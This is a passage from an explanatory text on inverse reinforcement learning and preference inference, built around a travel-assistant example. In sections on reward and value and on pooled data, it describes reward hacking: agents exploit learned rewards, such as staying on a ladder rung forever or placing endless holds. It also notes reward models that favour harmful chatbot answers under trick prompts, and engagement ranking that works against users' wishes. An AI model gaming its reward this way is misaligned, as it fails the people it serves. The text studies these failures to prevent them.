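We also don't know the highest match rate possible on Google's data, so we can't tell whether 49.6% is poor or close to the best possible. In the two-route example, a single recommendation can match at most 75% of trips, by always choosing the faster route. The measure counts a route as wrong even if it differs from the driver's by one block. Average overlap with the driver's route, which gives partial credit, improved less for cars worldwide, from 69.1% to 72.1%. Barnes mentions improvements for users in live experiments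 but gives no figures, which would be better evidence that people preferred the new routes.

### When IRL is worth its cost

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists among the field's challenges that computation grows disproportionately with problem size. A designer should first ask whether the sequence can be treated as one choice. If the traveller picks from a short list of complete itineraries, the exponential choice model is enough. Google's team considered this approach with about five candidate routes per trip, but rejected it because the driver's actual route was often not among them.

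IRL is most useful when the same preferences must guide behaviour towards many different goals. A reward function for road segments works for any destination, whereas a program that copies drivers' turns has to learn separately which turn suits each destination. Google can also do most of the computation before anyone asks for directions, by calculating every segment's reward in advance and then answering requests with an ordinary route-finding program. If a designer only wants to repeat what people did in the same circumstances, predicting their actions directly may take less computation.

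The method also needs a good model of what the person believed each action would lead to. This is easier for road networks, because drivers mostly know where a turn goes, than for fares, which travellers have to forecast. The traveller who waited until Friday may have thought that the chance of an €80 fare was 80%, not 50%. Waiting would then cost her €88 on average, and she would do it even if an early ticket were worth €20 to her. An assistant that used its own forecast instead of hers would mistake her optimism for indifference to having an early ticket.

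For the travel assistant, a reasonable compromise is to add a few complete plans to the choice model, such as "buy now" and "wait until Friday", each with an expected fare. This captures the main consequence of waiting without modelling everything the traveller might do during the week. The assistant would still have to find out what fare she expected.

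## Testing whether behaviour can identify the preferences behind it

A program can predict a traveller's bookings almost perfectly and still be wrong about what she wants. Sometimes this is due to a lack of *identifiability*, which means that several reward functions predict exactly the same behaviour, so even unlimited data would not single one out. In other cases it is due to *misspecification*, which means that the program's model of how she chooses differs from how she really chooses. Collecting more of the same data solves neither problem, and under misspecification it can increase the program's confidence in a wrong answer.

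### Reward functions that fit equally well

A constant reward fits any behaviour if the program assumes only that the traveller acts optimally. Ng and Russell needed a tie-break to avoid one such reward, the zero reward. The exponential choice model rules out constant rewards because it predicts random choices under them, and travellers don't book at random.

A less obvious ambiguity survives. *Potential-based shaping* changes a reward function R into

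R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and γ the discount factor. The potential Φ can give any number to each state, as long as final states get zero. Suppose a traveller can put a flight on hold before buying it, set γ to 1, and let Φ be 30 while a hold is active and 0 otherwise. The new reward adds a bonus of 30 when she places the hold and takes it back when the hold ends. Every complete trip earns the same total as before, so the same plans remain best, although anyone reading R′ would think that she enjoys holding flights.

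Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much each kind of evidence leaves undetermined about people's preferences. They assumed that data is unlimited, that people behave exactly as the model describes, and that β is known.

| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The full behaviour of an optimal user | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
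| The full behaviour of a user who follows the exponential model | Shaping, and shifts of reward between chance outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards of impossible events |
| Noisy comparisons of complete sequences | Shaping with equal potential at every starting state, and the rewards of events that never come up |
| Error-free comparisons of any two stretches | Always the scale, and in some environments everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero |

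Noisy comparisons reveal more about preferences than error-free ones because the rate of mistakes shows how strongly someone prefers one option to the other. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

Most of these ambiguities are harmless if the program only needs the best policy for the environment that produced the data. The exception is the ambiguity left by error-free comparisons. Knowing that a traveller prefers a fare of €80 to €110, and €110 to €120, doesn't tell us whether she would give up a guaranteed €110 fare for an even chance of paying €80 or €120.

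Few ambiguities stay harmless when the environment changes. The traveller in the earlier example could buy at €110 on Monday or wait for Friday's fare, which was equally likely to be €80 or €120. With a trip worth €500, waiting was worth 400 and buying 390. Suppose a faulty reward function adds −50 for waiting and finding the low fare, and +50 for waiting and finding the high one. These errors cancel on average, so we cannot detect them from her behaviour. But on another route, where the fare rises to €120 four times in five, waiting is really worth 388, while the faulty reward function values it at 388 + 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 50 = 418. Buying is still worth 390, so the assistant waits when it should buy.

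Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a data source cannot rule out this kind of shift, the learned reward can assign any value to actions whose outcome probabilities differ in the new environment. A designer can block the shift by making the reward independent of chance outcomes, though shaping can still mislead a program in a new environment. Combining sources helps where their gaps differ, but most sources have similar gaps within one environment. Observing people in several environments, such as routes on which fares move differently, is therefore a better remedy.

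### A rational user and her mirror image

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that remains no matter how many environments a program observes a person in. It arises because people make systematic mistakes and we don't know which ones. The paper models a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

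A traveller who books the 10:00 flight over the 06:00 one at the same fare may dislike early starts and choose the flight she likes better, or she may love early starts and reliably choose what she likes least. Her behaviour would be the same in every situation under either explanation, though we naturally assume the first. If a planner p maps a reward function R to behaviour, and the reversed planner −p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R), then −p(−R) = p(R). An assistant that accepted the second explanation would book her on early flights for every trip.

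When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and its reward function. Reversing both takes only two minus signs, so a sensible pair and its reverse are about equally simple. Some absurd pairs are simpler still, such as a reward of zero everywhere combined with a planner that ignores rewards and always outputs the observed behaviour. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour, and this pair contains hardly anything else. A realistic account needs more information, for instance about why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

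The claim about realistic accounts is only a conjecture, which the paper supports with qualitative evidence such as disagreement between cultures about what is rational. The result about mirror images is firmer, because it assumes only a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. This result is enough to rule out simplicity as the deciding principle, since no assistant can act sensibly on preferences inferred by a method that cannot distinguish R from −R.

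People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* that observation alone cannot supply, namely beliefs about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They show that a program needs some such assumptions, but not how many. The assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the perverse traveller. But it doesn't specify how much better they do, or in which situations, and most practical errors come from getting those details wrong.

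Some details of the user model can come from measurement. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes research that adds detail to the model by hand from research that learns the model from data. A travel service could learn it from data by paying volunteers to find the cheapest flight in two minutes and counting how often they miss it. Because the service knows the volunteers' goal, it can use their errors to infer their planner, the process that turns goals into choices. The service must still assume that people err in similar ways when they book for themselves.

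The service can also ask the user what she prefers. Formally, her answer, "I hate early starts", is one more action, and the perverse planner would produce the same sentence. The answer therefore helps only if people mostly mean what they say. That assumption is far easier to defend than a complete theory of human error, but it isn't perfectly reliable, because people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

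Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, analysed the standard models of the user and found that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. Whether a large error in the reward leads to bad decisions depends on the kind of mistake.

### A sold-out flight in the log

Suppose the traveller would pay €60 to avoid an early start (e = 60). She can book a 06:00 flight for €110 or a 10:00 flight for €190, so she takes the early one. A third flight, at 10:00 for €80, sold out an hour before she searched, but the log still lists it as available. The table shows what the assistant would infer in each case. The last column assumes that e was equally likely to be €60 or zero beforehand, and uses the earlier price weight of 0.0347 per euro.

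| Options the assistant assumes she had | Inference if she never errs | Probability that e is €60 |
|---|---|---|
| The two she could book | e is below €80 | 0.41 |
| Those two and the sold-out flight | e is below −€30 | 0.14 |

If the assistant is wrong about her options and makes no allowance for mistakes, it infers that she would pay at least €30 to get up early. Allowing for mistakes reduces the error but does not remove it, and further bookings of this kind would push the probability towards zero.

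In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) give a similar example of a shopper who never notices the cheap peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw them infers that she likes flashy packaging and high prices. They measured the effect of such mistakes with simulations in four small grid worlds. A simulated person demonstrated a route and a robot inferred the reward from it, sometimes with a wrong assumption about which routes the person could have shown.

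The median loss was zero for every type of error tested, because the robot's beliefs usually didn't shift enough to change its plan. The worst losses came when the robot wrongly counted the best route as available to the person and also left out routes that she could choose. A travel log has both errors if it includes sold-out flights and omits fares on rival websites. In the extreme case, the person's choice looks like the worst one available under her true reward, and the robot's beliefs shift strongly towards the opposite of that reward.

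Freedman and colleagues prove that errors cancel on average if the robot is as likely to assume too many options as too few, provided the best option is both available to the person and in the robot's assumed set. A travel service can't rely on this result, because stale inventory always makes it assume too many options.

### False beliefs and temptation

Even with an accurate list of available flights, a program can misread a traveller's preferences if the traveller is mistaken about what is on the list. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. In their example, people walk around a small grid of restaurants. Someone who takes a longer route past a closed noodle shop may want noodles and not know that the shop is closed. The program allows for that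 explanation, which a program that assumed full knowledge would have to rule out.

The bias they study is *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a delayed reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets the strength of the discounting. With k = 1 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so a person takes $100 today instead. If both payments are moved thirty days later, they are worth about $3.23 for the $100 and $3.44 for the $110, so she prefers to wait for the $110. She may therefore plan to wait, then take the $100 when it becomes available.

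In one test, a person ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model without this bias inferred that she preferred doughnuts. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café and had sometimes given in to temptation on the way. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people similar routes, along with earlier visits that suggested a liking for the café, and they also rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. The agreement suggests that the model captures how people interpret each other, but it can't show that the interpretation is right, because the walkers were invented. The test also doesn't settle whether the assistant should be guided by a person's impulses or her considered judgement.

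### Wrong assumptions about reliability

An error in β, the rationality parameter, does not distort e if the error is the same for every choice. The later departure was valued at $100 whatever the scale. Treating reliability as fixed when it varies between choices can distort e.

Suppose travellers in that example compare fares in the morning, when they are careful, and pick departure times late at night, when they are half as reliable. With equal fares, careful travellers would take the later flight 97% of the time and tired ones 85%. A program that uses one β for everything attributes the lower figure to a weaker dislike of early starts. It combines the morning's price weight of 0.0347 with a departure weight of ln(85/15) = 1.73 and gets e = $50, half the true figure. More bookings would reduce the uncertainty around this estimate without correcting it.

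### Pooled data and the Borda count

Most services fit one reward function to many users without giving the model information about their circumstances. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. Hidden context could be who is choosing, their mood, or the instructions an annotator had.

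Suppose 70% of customers are €10 better off with an early flight than with a later one, and the other 30%, who travel with small children, are €180 worse off. On average, the early flight leaves customers €47 worse off. Yet 70% of customers prefer it, so a reward model trained on comparisons between the two flights ranks it first. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot that stops mentioning a grant for poorer students, because most of the users who rate it are well off and would rather read about something else.

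If the data cover all pairs equally, the usual Bradley–Terry fitting provably ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the others. The ranking of two options can therefore depend on a third. Suppose 60% of customers rank an early flight first, a later one second and an overnight one last, and 40% rank the later flight first, the overnight one second and the early one last. The early flight wins 60% of its comparisons with the later one, but including the overnight flight puts the later one first, with an average share of 70% against the early flight's 60%.

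| Flight | Against early | Against later | Against overnight | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Later | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Overnight | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The later flight ranks first, though most customers prefer the early one. If the team leaves the overnight flight out of the data, the early flight ranks above the later one.

Pooling comparisons doesn't distort the ranking of options if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, independently. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that otherwise no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone, because comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer one option to another. They add that users who understand the system may have a reason to misreport their preferences, as voters do under a Borda count.

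One method predicts a spread of scores for each option instead of a single score, then uses r² to measure the share of the variation that the visible features explain. Researchers tested it on chatbot comparisons in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 when the researchers combined the two and hid which question each annotator was answering. Ordinary inconsistency also lowers r², so a drop after combining datasets is better evidence of a hidden influence than any single value is.

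Developers can also use the spread to make a system more cautious. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. With one version of the new method, scoring each answer by the low end of its range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

### Confusing reward with value

Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy, in which case she would be happier with a healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses this example to distinguish the reward of a state from its value, which also counts the rewards it leads to. People's choices usually reflect value. If people compare single steps from the same starting point and judge each by where it leads,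 the standard fitting method learns each state's value and labels it as reward.

Marklund and colleagues construct a case with three states in which even slightly confusing progress towards a goal with the goal itself produces the worst possible result. A program waits in a common state worth 0, which it leaves once in every 1/ε attempts. It then passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal worth M, and returns to the start. With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, always moving on earns about 0.97 per step. If the learned reward gives the intermediate state 5 instead of −1, moving on appears to earn 1.03 per step and staying in the intermediate state appears to earn 5. The program therefore stays there, at a true reward of −1 per step.

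Shaping also gives credit for progress, but takes it back when the program leaves the state, whereas here the program can collect the credit repeatedly. According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is vulnerable when the goal is hard to revisit and some valuable but unrewarding step towards it is easy to repeat. Booking a trip may meet both conditions, because a traveller flies a few times a year, while an assistant that had learned to value holds could place them all day.

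Their theorem covers only the three-state case, and they expect their definition of the confusion to be too strict for real settings. The best evidence that this confusion happens in practice comes from earlier Atari experiments. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player must climb a ladder to fetch a key, but a program trained on a learned reward stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

### What decisions under uncertainty reveal

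Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, find that uncertainty about the facts can make it easier to learn a person's preferences from their behaviour. They study *inverse decision theory*, which uses a series of yes-or-no decisions to infer how a person weighs two kinds of mistake.

Suppose a traveller can either accept a tight connection or pay for a longer layover. Let c measure how bad a needless long layover is for her, and 1 − c how bad a missed connection is. She should pay whenever the chance of missing the tight connection is at least c. If she accepts a 10% risk and refuses a 20% one, c lies between 0.1 and 0.2, so a missed connection is between four and nine times as bad for her as a needless wait. If every connection were certain to work or certain to fail, all travellers would decide alike, and we could not learn anything about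 c from their decisions.

The number of decisions needed is proportional to 1/(p × ε), where ε is now the desired precision and p measures how often cases fall close to her threshold. A few dozen close cases are more informative than thousands of easy ones. These results assume that the program knows the true odds, and the simplest version also assumes that she knows them and decides optimally. Laidlaw and Russell show that close decisions can still reveal c exactly under some kinds of imperfect reasoning, such as ignoring part of the available information.

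### Checks before relying on an inferred reward

The easiest check is to invent travellers with known values of h and e, simulate their bookings from the lists the service really displayed, and see whether the fitting program recovers those values. If very different values fit the simulated bookings equally well, real bookings won't distinguish them either. The team should then look for other data, such as close decisions or routes with different fare patterns.

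If simulated travellers choose as the model assumes, the test can't reveal that the model is wrong. The team should repeat it with travellers who overlook a flight, misjudge Friday's fare or choose carelessly at night. It should also refit the model to the real data under several assumptions about options, beliefs and reliability, and separately for work and leisure trips. The assistant can reasonably use e if it stays between €50 and €70 throughout, but not if it changes sign when the team removes the sold-out flights.

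That comparison requires the service to record which flights were available at the time of each search. If a user books a flight that is missing from the record, the record is wrong. Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot fall back on a safe default when it sees a person make a choice it had assumed was impossible.

Accuracy on a random sample of held-out bookings is weak evidence, because those bookings share the conditions of the training data. A better test uses new routes or a period when fares followed a different pattern. Before release, the team should also have a planning program maximise the learned reward in simulation and examine what it does. Endless holds or repeated searches would suggest that the function rewards actions that users take only as a means to an end.

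Testing how well a model predicts behaviour cannot distinguish a reward function from its negative. To tell them apart, the team has to state its assumptions about users' competence and honesty, and then ask some travellers whether they wanted the flights they booked.

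## Testing whether choices match what users want on reflection

Suppose the company behind the travel assistant adds a feed of flight deals and short destination videos. A traveller who opens the app to check one fare often scrolls for forty minutes, and the program predicts almost perfectly which video will keep her there. The next morning she might say she had wanted ten minutes and regretted the other thirty. Her *reflective preference*, what she would want after thinking it over with adequate information, differs from the preference her scrolling seems to reveal. Predicting her behaviour more accurately would not expose the difference, because she does keep scrolling.

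### A user with two selves

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a media platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may hope the host will move the bowl. In their model, each user has an impulsive self, which reacts only to the item in front of her, and a deliberate self, which looks ahead. They treat the deliberate self's preferences as the user's own.

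The user watches one video after another, and four numbers describe what happens:

- v is the average value of a video to her deliberate self while she still wants more.
- W is what she could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each video, that she still wants more.
- p is the chance that a video appeals to her impulsive self, so that she starts the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this *moreishness*.

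A visit has two phases. While she wants to be there, she watches 1/(1 − q) videos on average and gains v − W from each. Once she has had enough, she goes on only as long as each video hooks her impulsive self. That adds p/(1 − p) videos on average, and each costs her W. Therefore

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

her own valuation = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the valuation would be negative, she doesn't open the app. Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5, and the company makes its videos steadily more moreish.

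| Moreishness (p) | Videos per visit | Her own valuation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | She stays away | 0 |

A company that tracks only session length would see steady progress until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, sessions are longest when the user's valuation has fallen to zero.

Better videos can lengthen sessions too. If p stays at zero and q rises from 0.5 to 0.8, she again watches five videos, but her valuation is 10. A five-video session is therefore consistent with a valuation of either 1 or 10, and her session log isn't enough to tell which is right.

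Some moreish content is also more enjoyable. If v rose by as much as p, her valuation would climb to about 4.17 at p = 0.29 and then fall. Engagement can also mislead even when users aren't acting on impulse, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough. A travel assistant that spread its fare comparison over six screens would have the same effect.

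The model assumes that the company wants its users to be happy, so the harm comes entirely from misreading their behaviour. It also assumes that tastes stay fixed and that the user correctly predicts how a visit will turn out. If she underestimated how impulsive she would be, she might keep opening the app at p = 0.85, where each visit leaves her worse off by about 1.67.

### The inversion problem

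Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) generalise this difficulty in *The Inversion Problem*. An inversion problem arises when a program's goal depends on a mental state that behavioural data do not measure directly, so its designers have to infer that state from behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to sonar. A submarine's crew records how long a sound takes to return, but to convert that time into a distance they need to know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound. Recording more echoes would not remove the need for this physics, and designers who infer mental states from behaviour similarly need some psychology.

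The same problem affects programs that imitate experts. Developers often train a program to read X-rays on radiologists' recorded diagnoses, but they want it to learn the radiologists' expertise. Studies suggest that radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A program that predicted every diagnosis perfectly would reproduce the mistakes radiologists make when tired. To correct for these mistakes, developers would need to know how long each radiologist had been working, which they typically don't record.

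Partial inversion can still help. *The Inversion Problem* counts correcting for position bias in search results as a success, even though nobody can reconstruct everything a searcher was thinking. But balancing several measured goals isn't inversion, because if neither clicks nor revenue measures what the traveller wants, the best compromise between them won't either.

### Twitter's ranking and users' stated preferences

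In early 2023, Twitter users could choose between a timeline that ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying or lingering, and one that showed the latest tweets from accounts they followed. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets from each of a user's two timelines. Each user then saw the tweets from both timelines shuffled together and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

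Users rated the engagement timeline only slightly higher overall than the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary), and rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Its tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about their opponents (by 0.17). Twitter's internal experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so it looked better when judged by time spent than by users' own ratings.

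The team also simulated a timeline from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty collected. This timeline contained less anger and partisanship. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the user's political opponents, and the drop in hostility from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A larger pool might have included civil tweets from opponents that users would have welcomed.

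The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and answering questions about twenty tweets may have tired them. The study is good evidence that engagement and stated preference can diverge within a single feed, but it doesn't show how users would have felt after months with a different ranking.

### Hurried choices and Facebook's rankings

One explanation for such gaps is that people often click automatically. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this by asking 981 people to choose films from recommendations with randomly assigned names that signalled the recommender's race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a fast clock that counted milliseconds, while others had fifteen minutes and a slow clock. People were more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, by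 3.1 percentage points when rushed and 1.4 points when they had plenty of time.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, did not reproduce the pattern. The own-group advantage was 0.8 points without time pressure and 0.5 points with it, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. Agan (2025) has since registered further online experiments under the same title.

The team also trained ranking algorithms on the choices. In the first experiment, the algorithm trained on rushed choices placed own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than others, compared with about one place for the algorithm trained on unhurried choices. In the second, the figures were 3.3 and 1.9, although the choices showed no clear bias. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages away much of the variation between individuals and then converts small differences in predicted clicks into whole places in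 a list. An algorithm can also magnify chance differences in this way, so the second result is weaker evidence than the first.

They then examined two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts and learns from quick reactions. People You May Know suggests new friends, whom users report choosing more deliberately. In the United States, 662 users rated posts in their News Feed from 1 to 7 according to how much they wanted to see them. Among posts with similar ratings, those from friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher. The team detected no difference in the friend suggestions of 436 users. In India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims, the News Feed gap was 1.11 places. They again detected no gap in friend suggestions, but with only 200 participants they could have missed a modest one.

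For 104 of the American users, the researchers also recorded recent reactions to posts. People from the user's own group had written 44.7% of the ten posts that users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten that Facebook showed, and 59.9% of the last ten that users had reacted to. Reactions were thus more skewed towards the user's own group than stated preferences were, and Facebook's ranking fell in between.

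Agan and colleagues call the Facebook results only suggestive, because the two algorithms differ in more than how deliberately people use them. The preference measures also differed, since users rated posts by how much they wanted to see them but rated suggested friends by how familiar they were, and people don't want to befriend everyone they recognise.

On Twitter, by contrast, ranking by stated preferences favoured users' own political side by removing opponents' tweets. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side partly on reflection, whereas racial and religious favouritism may be more impulsive. A designer therefore can't assume that reflective preferences will always show less group favouritism than clicks do.

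### Phone use that people would rather avoid

People who restrict their own future choices give more direct evidence that their impulses conflict with what they want on reflection. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) review an experiment they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. An app recorded how long participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, and the team counted all of this time as social media use.

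One group could set daily time limits that took effect the next day. The limits were optional, but 89% of the group set them, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Participants were willing to pay $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three weeks. People who expected to stop when they intended to would have little reason to pay for a tool that made them stop.

The team also paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, these participants still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that part of people's use is habit.

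Combining these results with an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. Unlike the demand for limits, this figure depends on the model. It also varies widely between people. The estimate was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%, so a recommender that applied the same correction to everyone would correct too much or too little for many of them.

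People can overuse apps and still be better off with them than without them. The researchers put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States, while estimates of individual platforms' value range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. They recruited participants through Facebook advertisements and guided them through setting limits, so a time-limit feature that users had to find in a menu would probably have a smaller effect. The study also predates much of the growth in short videos.

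### Signals other than engagement

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute. The participants saw much unrealised potential in these signals, but also obstacles, including the quantity and quality of the data. These are practitioners' judgements, and the experimental evidence varies greatly between signals.

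Surveys can help distinguish between explanations that fit the same usage log. In the numerical case with p = 0.75, the traveller wanted two videos and watched five. If she reports wanting two, the company can set the three extra videos equal to p/(1 − p) and solve for p. It can also check how satisfaction varies with session length. In the two-selves model, satisfaction falls once sessions are long enough if p is greater than q, and eventually rises if q is greater than p. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising regretted time, because a user who never opens the app has no regretted time.

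Few users answer surveys, so their answers are most useful for learning where behaviour misleads. Agan and colleagues propose collecting both ratings and clicks from a small sample, predicting the gap between them from each item's features, and using that prediction to correct the ranking for everyone. A variant compares quick actions, such as watching a video, with slower ones, such as commenting on it. Their paper reports no trial of either correction. The variant also has to assume how people would behave if they deliberated more than they did anywhere in the data. For example, in the first film experiment, extra time cut the own-group advantage from 3.1 points to 1.4. With still more time, the advantage might have disappeared or levelled off at 1 point.

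Quality ratings come from someone other than the user. A rater could check whether a €49 deal includes a bag, which the traveller may not know when she clicks. But raters apply their own standards or the company's. Milli and colleagues tried something similar in simulation by breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without political hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content compared with the engagement timeline and did not increase users' exposure to their own side, but someone still had to decide that hostility should be penalised.

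*Retention*, whether people keep coming back, is a slower signal. In the two-selves model, the deliberate self decides whether to open the app, so return visits should reveal more than session length does about how much the user values it. Suppose half the app's users have an outside option W worth 1 and half have one worth 2, with v and q as before. At p = 0, everyone visits and watches two videos. At p = 0.75, the first half watch five and the second half stay away. The average visit grows from two videos to five and total viewing rises by a quarter, but the app loses half its users. Milli and colleagues cite a 2024 recommender by Agarwal and colleagues that assesses whether its recommendations served users' considered preferences by modelling when those users return.

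Habit makes retention a weaker signal, because people may return to something they would rather use less. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott and colleagues also found that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems. Retention is an even poorer guide for flight booking, where a traveller may stay away for four months because her last booking was perfect.

User controls have the strongest experimental support here, since the time-limit trial randomly assigned access to them. They can also help test whether users want to keep watching. If many leave as soon as the feed suggests a break, they had probably been watching for longer than they wanted. But a control such as a "do not recommend" button produces far less data than clicks do, and a user who never uses it may be content or may not have noticed it.

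### Why stated preferences can mislead too

Survey answers don't directly measure what people want either. The two-selves model assumes that the deliberate self's preferences are the true ones, and Agan and colleagues concede that there is no definitive way to know someone's true preferences. A traveller who says she wants documentaries about rail journeys but watches beach videos may be describing the person she would like to be.

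Concern for self-image could have affected the Facebook ratings, since few people want to appear to prefer friends of their own race. Agan and colleagues did not tell participants that the study concerned race, and none of the 50 they asked guessed its purpose. Their other argument, that the same concern should have distorted answers about suggested friends, is less convincing because those answers were about familiarity.

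Memory causes other errors. A traveller asked in January about a flight she booked in October may remember the delay and forget how little she paid. Asking her as soon as she books avoids this, but she will have had no time to reflect and won't yet have taken the flight. The Twitter users answered just after reading each tweet, so their answers may fall well short of considered judgements.

*The Inversion Problem* notes that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones when people have had plenty of practice in a predictable environment. For example, a frequent flyer who immediately rejects a 35-minute connection may be right even if she can't explain why.

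A choice made in advance can be as considered as a survey answer and, like a purchase, can be informative because it costs the user something. The people who were willing to pay for time limits made that decision away from the temptation. The travel assistant could let a traveller set a rule on Sunday, such as "no flights before seven", and ask for confirmation if she tries to break it during a midnight sale. If she does break it, she may have given in to the countdown clock, or she may not have foreseen a saving of €90. The assistant should ask her later which it was.

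### Comparing a behavioural reward with a reflective one

A team can compare users' choices with what they say on reflection without assuming that either is right. For example, bookings made during countdown sales might imply that travellers would pay €20 to avoid an early start, while their answers a week later imply €60.

1. **Define reflection before collecting any data.** The team might ask each traveller one week after booking, with the full fare, journey time and baggage charges on the screen, and again after the trip.
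2. **Sample searches at random and include options that the current ranking places low.** Engagement had already selected about half the tweets in the Twitter simulation, which limited what users could say they wanted.
3. **Fit both rewards to the same options.** It should compare them in euros, or by which flight each ranks first, not by raw utilities.
4. **Measure how consistent people's answers are.** Some travellers should answer the same questions again a few weeks later. If the two rewards disagree about 30% of pairs of flights, and people contradict their own earlier answers about 25%, noise could explain much of the disagreement.
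5. **Find out where the rewards disagree.** The gap may appear only in countdown sales, late at night or among a minority of travellers. In that case, the team should correct the reward for those cases and leave the rest alone.
6. **Run a randomised trial.** Each traveller gets an assistant that uses one of the two rewards, and the team compares results only for searches where the rewards favour different flights. Here, those are searches in which the later flight costs between €20 and €60 more. The outcomes should be ones that neither reward learned from, such as rebookings or what travellers would pay to keep their version of the assistant.
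7. **Apply a decision rule that the team wrote before the trial.** The assistant should use whichever reward did better in each kind of search. If the trial can't separate them, it can show the traveller both flights, with the difference in fare, and let her choose without a countdown.

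## Completing the specification while preferences remain uncertain

Even a careful team may still have two plausible reward functions for a new traveller, one based only on the fare and one that also includes travel time. The assistant still has to book a flight. It can choose the one that scores best on the average of the two functions, choose one that is tolerable under both, or find out more first.

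### The written objective as evidence

The instruction "find the cheapest flight" gives the assistant one piece of evidence before the traveller has done anything. Jeon and colleagues treat such an instruction as a choice that its designer made, and *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) shows how a machine can infer the intended reward from it.

In their example, Alice writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later meets lava, which the function doesn't penalise, and if it takes the function literally, it drives straight in. But a function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's maps, so her choice of function gives no evidence that she is indifferent to lava.

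The likelihood makes this precise:

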